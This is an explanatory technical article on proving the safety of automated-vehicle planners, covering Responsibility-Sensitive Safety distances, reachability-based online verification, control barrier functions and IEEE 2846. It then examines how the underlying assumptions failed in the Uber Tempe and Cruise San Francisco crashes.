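Whether an automated vehicle can stop safely behind a stationary car depends only on the distance between them and the vehicle's own speed and braking ability. For moving traffic, engineers also set bounds on what other people could do, such as how hard the car in front could brake, rather than forecasting what they will do. They then prove that a plan is safe for every behaviour within those bounds.

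Testing alone can hardly give the same assurance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) put the rate of fatal crashes at about one per million hours of human driving, and suggest that the public will expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one per billion hours on the road would take about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, and engineers would have to repeat the test after any change to the planning software.

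### The safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the automated-driving company Mobileye developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that expresses the legal duty to take reasonable care as a set of formulas. The simplest formula requires a gap to the car in front that is large enough to avoid a collision under the worst behaviour a driver should reasonably expect.

Suppose the ego vehicle drives at speed $v_r$ behind a car driving at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking that RSS assumes, until it stops. The ego vehicle speeds up at its maximum acceleration $a$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at only $b_{\min}$, the gentlest braking that the rule allows.

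Before it starts to brake, the ego vehicle covers $v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2$ and reaches a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. Stopping from there takes a further $(v_r + a\rho)^2/2b_{\min}$. The front car covers $v_f^2/2b_{\max}$ before it stops. The gap has to make up the difference:

$$d_{\min} = \left[\, v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}} \,\right]_+ .$$

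The brackets with the plus sign turn a negative result into zero. If both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 1 second, the ego vehicle accelerates at up to 2 m/s², and the two braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s², the formula gives

$$d_{\min} = 20 + 1 + \frac{22^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 21 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ m}.$$

If $b_{\min}$ is smaller than $b_{\max}$, we only need to compare where the cars stop. Once the ego vehicle is faster than the other car, it stays faster until both have stopped, so the gap is smallest either at the start or at the end.

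The result depends heavily on the chosen values. Each row of the table changes one of them and keeps the rest of the example.

| Change | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| Ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 81.5 m |

The last row removes the limit on the front car's braking, so the ego vehicle has to treat every car ahead as if it were already stationary. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because it would prevent traffic from flowing normally. Even the 56.5-metre gap in the example takes 2.8 seconds to drive, while they observe that highway drivers often leave less than 1.5 seconds. A higher limit on the front car's braking is more likely to hold, but it makes the ego vehicle drive more timidly. They argue that regulators should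 choose the values, and that these could differ between wet and dry roads.

### The response to a dangerous situation

RSS classifies any gap shorter than $d_{\min}$ as dangerous, even if both cars are driving steadily. For $\rho$ seconds after the gap becomes too short, the ego vehicle may do anything except accelerate faster than $a$. It must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until it stops or the gap is safe again. If it stops, it must not set off again while the gap is too short.

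In the example, suppose the gap is exactly 56.5 metres when the front car starts to brake at 8 m/s². The front car stops after 2.5 seconds and 25 metres. If the ego vehicle responds in the worst way the rule permits, it reaches 22 m/s after one second, then brakes at 4 m/s² and stops after a total of 6.5 seconds and 81.5 metres, just touching the front car. If it brakes earlier or harder, it stops before reaching the front car.

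This argument covers a whole drive by induction. The ego vehicle sets off only when the gap is safe. The gap must become too short before the ego vehicle can hit the car in front, and at that moment there is still just enough room for the required response. The response ends either with a safe gap or with the ego vehicle standing still until the gap is safe. Either way, the next stretch of driving starts with a safe gap, so the same reasoning applies.

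When several road users are nearby, the ego vehicle calculates its response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. This works only because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose duties that cannot conflict. If a driver also had to speed up whenever someone approached quickly from behind, that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

Similar formulas cover sideways movement. Two cars are in danger only if they are too close both along the road and across it, and the required response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. A car that drifts towards another beside it must stop drifting, and one that comes too close from behind must brake. When two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, both must brake, so the safe distance includes both stopping distances. If each is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s²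 after the same one-second response, the safe distance is 163 metres.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified RSS for cars driving in the same direction and for cars driving towards each other. It modeled the two cases separately, assuming that a car has to stop and change gear before it can reverse direction.

### A guarantee about blame

No planner can guarantee that its vehicle will never be in a crash. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car on a busy highway with other cars close in front, behind and on both sides, a position it could avoid only by staying off the road. If one of those cars steers into it, the car in the middle cannot get out of the way.

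Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), it can be proved that a vehicle that follows the rules will not be responsible for a crash, in the sense that it never fails to make a required response. Suppose a pedestrian is standing on the pavement at a red light while the vehicle approaches on green. RSS allows the vehicle to continue at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out while the vehicle still has a safe distance, the vehicle must brake, although it has the right of way. If the pedestrian steps out later and the vehicle hits them, the vehicle is not responsible under RSS. On a residential street, where the pedestrian has priority, the vehicle must be able to stop before it reaches any place the pedestrian could soon occupy. For a pedestrian who is standing still, reacts within half a second, and accelerates and brakes at 2 m/s², those places form a circle with a radius of half a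 metre.

Some crashes may have no responsible party under RSS. If the car ahead swerves around a stationary car at the last moment, the ego vehicle behind it may be unable to stop or swerve. RSS allows the ego vehicle to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance, so the ego vehicle is not responsible for hitting the stationary car. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not involved in the collision.

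The ego vehicle must also avoid a crash when another driver fails to respond properly, if it can do so without endangering anyone else. It chooses its manoeuvre by assuming that the other driver will carry on as before, so this duty reduces the number of crashes without ruling them out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also prove that no collisions would occur if every road user followed all the rules. Many people do not, so the narrower result about the ego vehicle's own conduct is more useful. Mobileye expresses this result as a target of zero crashes caused by "driving policy", its term for the planner's decisions.

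### Computing every position that others could reach

RSS provides formulas for particular arrangements, such as two cars in one lane, whereas online verification computes what could happen in the scene around the vehicle as it drives. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated the idea in test drives with an automated vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University. *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* (Pek, Koschi and Althoff) later placed such a check between the planner and the controller, where it can work with any planner, including a learned one.

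The check starts from the reachable set of each road user, which contains every state that the road user could be in at time $t$:

$$\mathcal{R}(t) = \{\, x(t) \;:\; \dot{x} = f(x, u),\ \ x(0) \in \mathcal{X}_0,\ \ u(s) \in \mathcal{U} \text{ for all } s \le t \,\}.$$

Here $x$ is the road user's state, such as position and speed, and $f$ describes how the road user moves. The set $\mathcal{X}_0$ contains all starting states compatible with the measurement error, and $\mathcal{U}$ contains all steering, braking and acceleration that the engineers consider possible. From the reachable set and the road user's dimensions, the software computes the occupancy $O(t)$, the area of road that the road user could cover at time $t$.

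These areas grow quickly. Pek and colleagues assume that vehicles can brake or accelerate at up to 8 m/s². A car travelling at 20 m/s could then be 16 to 24 metres further along the road after one second, 24 to 56 metres after two, and 25 to 96 metres after three. A planner that had to avoid all of these areas would soon have no room left to drive.

To keep the areas small, Pek and colleagues initially assume that other road users obey the law. They assume that drivers do not reverse along a lane, do not move into a lane meant for the opposite direction, and stop accelerating at a set maximum speed. A maximum of 25 m/s, for example, would reduce the farthest position after three seconds from 96 to about 73 metres. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for that road user and computes a larger area.

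Exact models of vehicles and people would take too long to compute. According to the Technical University of Munich (TUM), in *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, the researchers therefore use simplified models that allow more movement than the real road user is capable of. The area reachable in the simplified model contains every position the real road user could reach, so a plan that avoids this area also avoids all of those positions. Because the area is larger than necessary, the software also rejects some plans that would have been safe.

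### Accepting a plan

A planner usually produces its intended trajectory from the most likely behaviour of others, such as driving on at the same speed. Pek and colleagues do not try to verify all of it. They keep only its first part and attach a fail-safe trajectory, which takes the vehicle to a safe state by braking or swerving. The software accepts the combination only if

$$O_{\text{ego}}(t) \cap O_b(t) = \emptyset \quad \text{for every road user } b \text{ and every } t \in [0, t_h],$$

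where $t_h$ is the time at which the fail-safe trajectory ends. In words, the area that the ego vehicle could cover never overlaps with an area that anyone else could cover. The ego vehicle's own area allows for sensor noise, disturbances and the controller's failure to follow the trajectory exactly.

The verified trajectory lasts only a few seconds, so safety afterwards depends on the state in which it ends. *SanDRA* (2025) requires it to end in an "invariably safe state", from which the vehicle can remain safe indefinitely. Following another car at the RSS distance is such a state under the RSS assumptions, because the ego vehicle can always stop behind that car.

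The horizon $t_h$ must be long enough for the vehicle to reach a safe state. Stopping from 20 m/s takes 10 seconds when braking at a comfortable 2 m/s², but 5 seconds at 4 m/s². *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that gentler fail-safe manoeuvres make the vehicle more cautious in ordinary driving, because the areas other road users could occupy grow for longer and the software rejects more plans. The paper uses 4 m/s² as a compromise.

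### From one planning cycle to the next

Suppose the ego vehicle has a verified plan to drive on for half a second and then brake to a stop. During that half-second, the planner proposes another short stretch of driving, and the software looks for a fail-safe trajectory that begins where that stretch ends. If the software finds one and verifies the stretch and the trajectory together in time, they replace the old plan, and the vehicle drives on without braking. The process then repeats.

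Suppose a car in the next lane begins to cut in and no new plan passes the check. The vehicle then carries out the stored braking manoeuvre. That manoeuvre is still safe because the software already checked it against the other car's reachable set, which covers every movement the car could make within the assumptions, including this cut-in and anything that could follow it.

If the vehicle has a verified fallback plan in the first cycle, it therefore has one in every later cycle, because it either obtains a new one or follows the old one, which ends in a safe state. A poor planner would make the vehicle stop often but would not invalidate the proof.

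Pek and colleagues store the verified trajectory in a separate memory with a backup. If the main computer fails or takes too long, the controller can still carry out the stored manoeuvre. They also argue that only the checking software would need certification, so engineers could change the planner freely. Their prototypes of the checking modules have a few thousand lines of code, which is short enough for tools that prove programs correct.

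### What the tests of online verification found

Pek and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenarios. In one, the automated vehicle was driving at 23 m/s on a highway, and a slower car in the next lane might suddenly pull in front of it. The planner assumed that the other cars would keep their speed. The software found a fail-safe trajectory onto the shoulder lane that avoided every position the other cars could reach within 4 seconds. The computation took 16 milliseconds on a 1.4 GHz processor, including 11 milliseconds to calculate the areas the other cars could occupy.

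The other scenario came from a recording that BMW supplied. A pedestrian stepped into the road against a red light, about 20 metres ahead of the ego vehicle, which was driving at 13.8 m/s (50 km/h). Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 4.8 m/s², which a car can easily achieve on a dry road. The software computed the pedestrian's possible positions without assuming that people wait for the light, and the fail-safe trajectory avoided the pedestrian. The computation took 14 milliseconds, during which the vehicle travelled about 19 centimetres. The two scenarios show that the calculation is fast enough, but they cannot show how often the vehicle would need to brake for dangers that never materialise.

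A larger evaluation followed in 2020, in a journal article by Pek, Stefanie Manzinger, Koschi and Althoff. TUM reports that the team recorded traffic during test drives in Munich and rebuilt it as a simulation. The software looked three to six seconds ahead and allowed the vehicle to follow only routes with a verified emergency manoeuvre. Althoff says that the software prevented accidents, brought the vehicle to a safe stop in emergencies and did not make its driving worse. TUM does not give the number of scenarios, the rate of interventions or a comparison with another system. Without these, readers cannot judge how widely his claim about driving performance holds. That claim matters most because a vehicle that hardly moves would also avoid accidents.

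### Control barrier functions

Online verification examines a whole trajectory, whereas a control barrier function limits what the vehicle may do at each instant. Engineers choose a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is zero or positive in every safe state and negative elsewhere. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, prove that a system that starts in a safe state will stay in one if its controls always satisfy

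$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Li and colleagues used a step-by-step version of this inequality in their junction tests, so that the margin could approach zero without becoming negative. Some older methods did not allow $h$ to fall anywhere, so a car could never have closed a gap, however long.

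For a vehicle approaching a stationary car at distance $d$, a suitable choice is the distance left over after braking at a rate $b$:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the inequality becomes a limit on the acceleration $a$:

$$a \le b\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

Let $v = 20$ m/s, $b = 4$ m/s² and $\gamma = 1$ per second. At a distance of 80 metres, $h$ is 30 metres and the vehicle may still accelerate at 2 m/s². At 60 metres, $h$ is 10 metres and it must brake at 2 m/s² or more. At 50 metres, $h$ is zero and it must brake at 4 m/s². The limit never requires braking harder than $b$ while $h$ is zero or positive, so a vehicle that can brake at $b$ can always comply. The distance $d$ alone would not work as the barrier function, because the brakes cannot change the vehicle's speed instantly.

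Ames and colleagues impose the inequality as a hard constraint in a small optimisation problem that the controller solves repeatedly as the vehicle drives. They treat goals such as holding a set speed as soft constraints. They apply the method in simulation to cruise control and lane keeping, including a case where the car ahead changes speed within known limits.

The result weakens in proportion to the error in the vehicle's model. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays in a set somewhat larger than the original safe one. In the example, if weak brakes make $h$ fall up to 0.5 m/s faster than the model predicts, $h$ can drop to −0.5 metres. Engineers could compensate with an extra half metre of clearance, but only if they know a bound on the error.

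### The premises

The three methods use different mathematics, but their proofs need the same five premises.

| Premise | RSS | Online verification | Control barrier functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct perception | The gap and both speeds are right | Every road user is detected, with errors inside known bounds | The state $x$ is right |
| Bounded behaviour by others | The front car brakes at no more than $b_{\max}$ | Others stay within the limits on acceleration and the traffic rules assumed for them | Other vehicles' movements stay within the limits used to derive the constraint |
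| Correct vehicle model | The ego vehicle can brake at $b_{\min}$ | It stays within the computed deviation from its trajectory | It moves as the equations predict |
| Timely computation | It responds within $\rho$ | A new plan is ready in time, or the stored one is available | New controls are ready at each step |
| Safe starting state | The gap is safe when it sets off | It has a verified trajectory at the start | $h(x) \ge 0$ at the start |

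A proof cannot establish its own premises, so engineers need other evidence for them. Mobileye treats perception as something to measure, since a car is either there or not and engineers can count how often the system misses one. It uses two separate perception systems, one with only cameras and the other with radar and laser scanners. If each made a dangerous error about once in 30,000 hours, and the errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to test such a design, instead of the billion hours needed to test the vehicle as a whole, but this adds the premise that the two systems' errors are independent.

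Assumed limits on other people's behaviour are harder to settle because they involve a judgement about acceptable risk. A pedestrian could run into the road from behind any parked car, and a vehicle that allowed for the fastest possible runner would have to drive very slowly down every residential street. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, propose that companies state openly where they draw the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk. They also want the whole system to fail no more often than human drivers do, which a proof about the planner alone cannot show.

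### Stating the assumptions under IEEE 2846

A working group of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body, published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022. It sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that developers must consider for "safety-related models", a category that includes planners and separate safety checks.

An overview that the working group presented shortly before the standard's approval, IEEE (2022), defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The group went through a set of common scenarios, such as following another road user, meeting oncoming traffic and crossing a junction with a blocked view. For each kind of road user, it then identified the quantities that matter for safety. When the ego vehicle follows a car, for example, developers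 have to assume a limit on that car's braking:

$$\beta^{\text{lon}}(t) \le \beta^{\text{lon}}_{\max}.$$

This is the same assumption as $b_{\max}$ in RSS. For a road user behind the ego vehicle, the assumptions are a maximum acceleration, a minimum braking rate and a maximum response time. For a pedestrian crossing the road, they include a maximum speed.

The overview gives these limits as symbols without numbers, so developers have to choose the values. At the time, the group knew of only two such assumptions in regulation. An international rule for automated lane keeping treats a need to brake at more than 5 m/s² as an emergency. A German rule allows developers to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². Using that value lengthens the RSS distance in the example from 56.5 to 61.5 metres.

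The working group's review of 30 technical documents shows how much the assumed pedestrian speed can matter. One source gave an average of 1.5 m/s for pedestrians on a crosswalk. Another recorded a maximum of 4.6 m/s for people crossing a junction where they should not, and the highest figure for a running person was 12.4 m/s. In two seconds, these speeds cover 3, 9 and 25 metres. Many people would exceed a limit based on the average, while a limit based on the highest figure would make the ego vehicle stop for pedestrians far from the road.

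The standard also lists ways to check that a model uses the required assumptions, from formal proof to driving on public roads, but it sets no pass mark. A later document, IEEE (2024), gives guidance on choosing values for a particular situation, updating them as the situation changes and validating the choice. Two companies can therefore follow the standard but prove different things about their vehicles. To compare their claims, a regulator would need the values each company chose as well as the proofs.

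Data on how people behave can help to choose these limits, but the proofs do not depend on how often a situation appears in a planner's training data. If the front car brakes harder than the assumed limit, the proof no longer rules out a crash, even if such braking was common in that data.

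## When do the assumptions behind explicit constraints fail?

Each of the five premises can be false on a real road. Investigators have reconstructed two crashes, in Tempe in 2018 and in San Francisco in 2023, closely enough to show which assumptions failed. For other cases, such as a road more slippery than a proof assumed, simple arithmetic shows how serious the consequences would be.

### A pedestrian with changing labels

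On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, at about 20 m/s (45 mph) struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

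The vehicle's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Based on the recorded speeds and positions, the vehicle was then about 108 metres away, so braking at less than 2 m/s² would have stopped it in time. It did not brake because it failed to predict that she would cross its path.

The system sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It forecast an object's path from its earlier positions and a likely goal, which depended on its class. For example, the likely goal of a vehicle in a traffic lane was to continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the system discarded its earlier positions. It treated anything classed as "other" as stationary.

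The woman's label alternated between vehicle and "other" several times, then changed to bicycle, back to "other" and to bicycle again. Each change erased the evidence that she was moving sideways. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, the system forecast either that she would stay where she was or that she would travel along the next lane. A planner with a hard constraint against collisions would have accepted the same trajectory, because neither forecast put her in the vehicle's path.

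Uber's engineers also designed the system on the assumption that pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal of crossing the road, although the company's test drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The system could still infer a crossing from a pedestrian's movement, but only while it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

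Engineers can repair both faults without switching to a learned planner. Uber changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and to treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal for a pedestrian. In the company's own simulation of the crash, the revised software recognised the woman at 88 metres and braked in time. This result is weak evidence about other scenes, since the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one.

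Online verification offers a more general remedy, because it does not depend on predicting where someone intends to go. The woman reached the point of impact at walking pace. If the software had calculated every position an unidentified object could reach at that pace in any direction, it would have included the point of impact from the first detection onwards, however it classified her. But the vehicle would then have to allow for the same range of movement by every other unidentified object near the road.

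A human operator was supposed to intervene, so the crash does not show what the software alone would have caused in normal testing. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment procedures among the contributing factors.

### A response that came too late

The proofs also assume that the vehicle responds within a stated time, but Uber's engineers had added a delay because they were worried about false alarms. If avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, without alerting the operator. If it still could not avoid the collision within those limits after that second, it sounded an alert and slowed down only gradually.

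In Tempe, this delay began 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the vehicle was about 22 metres from the woman. To stop in time, the vehicle needed to brake at about 8.4 m/s², which was above the software's limit but below the roughly 9 m/s² that police estimated it could achieve on that road. Braking immediately at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 8 m/s. But even without the delay, the limit on how quickly braking could increase would have kept the impact speed above 15 m/s. The recorded speed just before the impact was 17 m/s.

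A delay like this also makes a following distance too short if engineers calculated it without the delay. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, increasing the response time from one second to two raises the required gap from 56.5 to 91 metres. Engineers can measure this delay and include it in the formula, so it is easier to correct for than a wrong forecast.

Uber's system also suppressed the brakes when a crash was unavoidable, which was a separate design error. A rulebook that measures the severity of a collision would rank full braking higher. Uber later removed the one-second delay and made the system brake even when braking could only reduce the impact speed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms at its new maximum test speed of 25 mph.

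Another written rule might have prevented the crash. The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which Uber's set-up switched off whenever the automated system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, the emergency braking avoided a collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph (4.5 m/s) in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the true success rate might be lower, but the results suggest that a simple rule acting on separate sensor information can compensate for errors in a more complex system.

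### Less grip than the proof assumed

In the earlier example of two cars 56.5 metres apart at 20 m/s, the front car brakes to a stop and the ego vehicle responds as late as the rule permits. The ego vehicle starts to brake at 22 m/s, 60.5 metres from the point where the front car stops.

The formula assumed that the ego vehicle could brake at 4 m/s² or more. If the road under its tyres allows only 3 m/s², its speed at the front car is

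$$\sqrt{22^2 - 2 \times 3 \times 60.5} = \sqrt{121} = 11 \text{ m/s}.$$

The ego vehicle collides at about 40 km/h even though it kept the prescribed gap and responded on time. With the correct braking rate, the prescribed gap would have been 76.7 metres.

The original gap can still be long enough on a slippery road. If neither car can brake harder than 3 m/s², the required gap is only 35 metres, because the front car also takes longer to stop. The danger arises when the front car brakes well but the ego vehicle brakes badly.

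Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, explain how assumptions about braking can fail. In snowy weather, the front car may brake on a cleared tyre track while the ego vehicle, a few metres behind and slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice. Worn tyres, hot brakes or a puddle can also reduce the ego vehicle's braking, and the front car can brake harder if its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. A front car that hits a fallen boulder stops faster than any brakes could stop it.

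Slopes matter too, because gravity pulls a vehicle downhill and the tyres press on the road with less force. If $\mu$ is the friction coefficient and $\theta$ the slope angle, the greatest possible deceleration going downhill is

$$b = g(\mu\cos\theta - \sin\theta).$$

A surface that allows braking at 4 m/s² on level ground allows only about 3 m/s² on a 10% downhill slope. Bends also reduce the braking available, because the tyres use part of their grip to turn the vehicle. On the same surface, a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s around a level bend with a radius of 150 metres would also be able to brake at only about 3 m/s², though more grip becomes available for braking as it slows.

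Koopman and colleagues also found a case missing from the analysis behind the RSS formula. The formula compares only where the cars stop, which is not enough if the ego vehicle can brake harder than the front car. Suppose both drive at 20 m/s, the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², with the same one-second response. The formula gives a gap of 1.25 metres. But the ego vehicle closes 3 metres during its response and another 4.5 metres before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of 7.5 metres. With only 1.25 metres, it hits the front car while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues corrected the formula for such cases.

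The simplest way to handle uncertain grip is to assume cautious values, but the resulting following distances can be too long for ordinary traffic. Koopman and colleagues calculated following distances at 25 m/s for different combinations of braking ability. When both cars had good brakes and a good surface, a typical distance was about 40 metres. When the following car was on ice and the front car could brake harder than 1 g, the distance was 727 metres, or 29 seconds of driving.

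One proposal is to divide the operational design domain into much smaller ones, called micro-ODDs. One might cover dry, level roads at a narrow range of speeds, and another might cover hills with patches of ice. Engineers prove a safe distance for the worst case in each, and the vehicle switches between them as conditions change. When the temperature is near freezing, for instance, the vehicle would adopt the cautious values before driving onto a bridge, without waiting to detect ice.

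This makes the problem more manageable but does not remove it, because the proof now depends on the vehicle choosing the right micro-ODD. Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that this could look like just moving the uncertainty, but argue that it is still useful to separate what engineers can prove from what the vehicle has to estimate. Intel funded the work, employed Weast and was using RSS in its test fleet with Mobileye, so the criticism came from people who wanted RSS to succeed.

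Estimating grip may also involve a learned model. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) considers one that estimates the friction available to the front car. Underestimating this friction is dangerous because the front car can then brake harder than the ego vehicle's calculation assumes. If the model implied braking of 4 m/s² when the front car could brake at 8 m/s², the calculated gap would fall from 56.5 to 31.5 metres. The formula would still be explicit, but its safety would depend on a learned estimate.

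### Streets with hidden people

A vehicle cannot check the position of someone it cannot see. It can, however, limit its speed so that it can stop within the stretch of road it can see to be clear. If that stretch is $D$ metres long, the response time is $\rho$ and the braking rate is $b$, the vehicle needs

$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b} \le D.$$

Solving for the highest speed gives

$$v_{\max} = b\left(\sqrt{\rho^2 + \frac{2D}{b}} - \rho\right).$$

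A vehicle that can see 15 metres ahead, responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within its view at speeds up to about 10.7 m/s (39 km/h). At 50 km/h, it would hit an obstacle at the end of its view at nearly 10 m/s. This speed constraint requires no training examples of hidden obstacles.

The formula is reliable for a stationary obstacle around a bend or beyond a crest. A child running out from between parked cars is harder to account for, because the road ahead can look clear until the child appears. A child who starts one metre to the side of the vehicle's path and runs at 3 m/s enters the path after a third of a second, before the vehicle has begun to brake. No speed above zero can then rule out contact, although a low speed makes serious injury less likely.

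Koopman and colleagues observe that treating every parked car as certain to conceal such a child would bring traffic to a standstill. They suggest adjusting the vehicle's caution to the evidence. The vehicle might need little extra caution on a residential street at night, but more when children are nearby. If a ball rolls into the road, the vehicle should slow to a very low speed because a child may follow the ball. They leave the mathematics of combining such evidence to future work.

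In the meantime, a cautious default could cover situations that engineers have not analysed in detail. One suggestion is a limit of less than 20 km/h in many circumstances, because a vehicle travelling at that speed can stop quickly and is less likely to kill a pedestrian if it hits one. With the braking and response time above, stopping from 20 km/h takes about 5.4 metres. Engineers could then raise the limit for conditions they have tested, such as a wide street with no parked cars.

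### Cautious limits that leave no way forward

Suppose an automated vehicle needs three seconds to clear the crosswalk when turning at a busy corner, and its planner forbids any movement that could lead to a collision with a pedestrian. If the planner assumes that people standing nearby could run at 12.4 m/s, the highest running speed in the IEEE working group's review, the vehicle must wait while anyone is within 37 metres of its path, so it might never turn on a busy day.

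The freezing robot problem, which Trautman and Krause described in 2010, can arise when the predicted positions of nearby people spread out so far that together they block every possible movement. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), a robot that does not model how people cooperate with it may still freeze even when it knows everyone's exact trajectory. In a dense crowd, the gap a robot needs may open only after people notice it moving and make room.

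One approach is therefore to model cooperation. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes a method called Interactive Gaussian Processes, which assumes that people and the robot jointly create feasible trajectories. In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) instead have the robot predict where pedestrians might surround it and steer away before it reaches that area. They combined this with a learned method of avoiding collisions and reported over 80% less freezing in difficult scenarios. They tested it on small indoor robots, which can change direction more freely than a car in a lane.

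Relying on cooperation weakens the worst-case guarantee, because a plan that depends on a pedestrian stepping aside may be unsafe if the pedestrian does not. Engineers can reduce this problem by taking expected cooperation into account when choosing the next movement, while still requiring the vehicle to be able to stop if nobody cooperates. For example, a vehicle creeping forward at 1 m/s, with a half-second response and braking at 4 m/s², stops in about 63 centimetres, so it can signal its intention to cross without committing to it.

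This works well where standing still is acceptable, as at a crowded crosswalk, but less well when merging onto a motorway, where stopping at the end of the slip road creates a new problem.

The alternative is to assume narrower limits on behaviour, which people can break. A driver may cross a solid line, a pedestrian may run against a red light, and some simulated cars in HUGSIM steer straight at the ego vehicle. Pek and colleagues' software drops a traffic-rule assumption once someone violates it, which restores a cautious forecast if the violation gives the vehicle enough warning. But if a driver swerves across the line from a few metres away, the new forecast may come too late for any safe manoeuvre.

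An RSS proof also depends on a safe gap, which the vehicle can lose when another car cuts in too closely. The vehicle can brake to restore the gap, but the proof does not rule out a crash if the other car stops abruptly before then. The vehicle could prevent this only by keeping enough distance from every car that might cut in, which would bring back the freezing problem.

### The Cruise crash and the missing rule

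On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into a detailed timeline.

The pedestrian crossed the robotaxi's lane against the signal and stopped in front of a Nissan in the next lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan struck her at 21.7 mph (9.7 m/s) and threw her towards the robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (8.3 m/s), ran over her with its front wheel and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

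Several assumptions had failed before the robotaxi reached the pedestrian. It more than doubled its speed while she was in its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary care when approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk. She did leave the lane, as predicted, but the extra speed left less time to react when she came back.

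The robotaxi also predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. After the Nissan struck her, the robotaxi tracked her only intermittently. When she entered its lane again, 6.6 metres ahead, immediate braking would still have avoided contact, but the robotaxi sent its braking command about half a second later.

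The robotaxi pulled over because of a rule about what to do after a collision. According to a recall document published by NHTSA, the US vehicle-safety regulator, Cruise vehicles would either stay put or pull out of traffic, depending on who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. The robotaxi misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over. A location error also contributed. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the vehicle did not detect that it was already in the lane next to the curb.

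Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, because a stationary vehicle can obstruct traffic or cause another crash. A rule to pull over did not adequately cover a person beneath the vehicle. A collision test could not protect her either, because the software had stopped tracking her and so had no object to avoid. Her lower legs were still visible to a side camera, but the system did not identify them as part of a person.

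Another written response limited the harm. The pedestrian's body caused a wheel to slip, and the robotaxi detected a problem with its own movement, though not the trapped pedestrian. It then entered a degraded mode that made it stop. Otherwise, it could have continued for up to 100 feet (30 metres).

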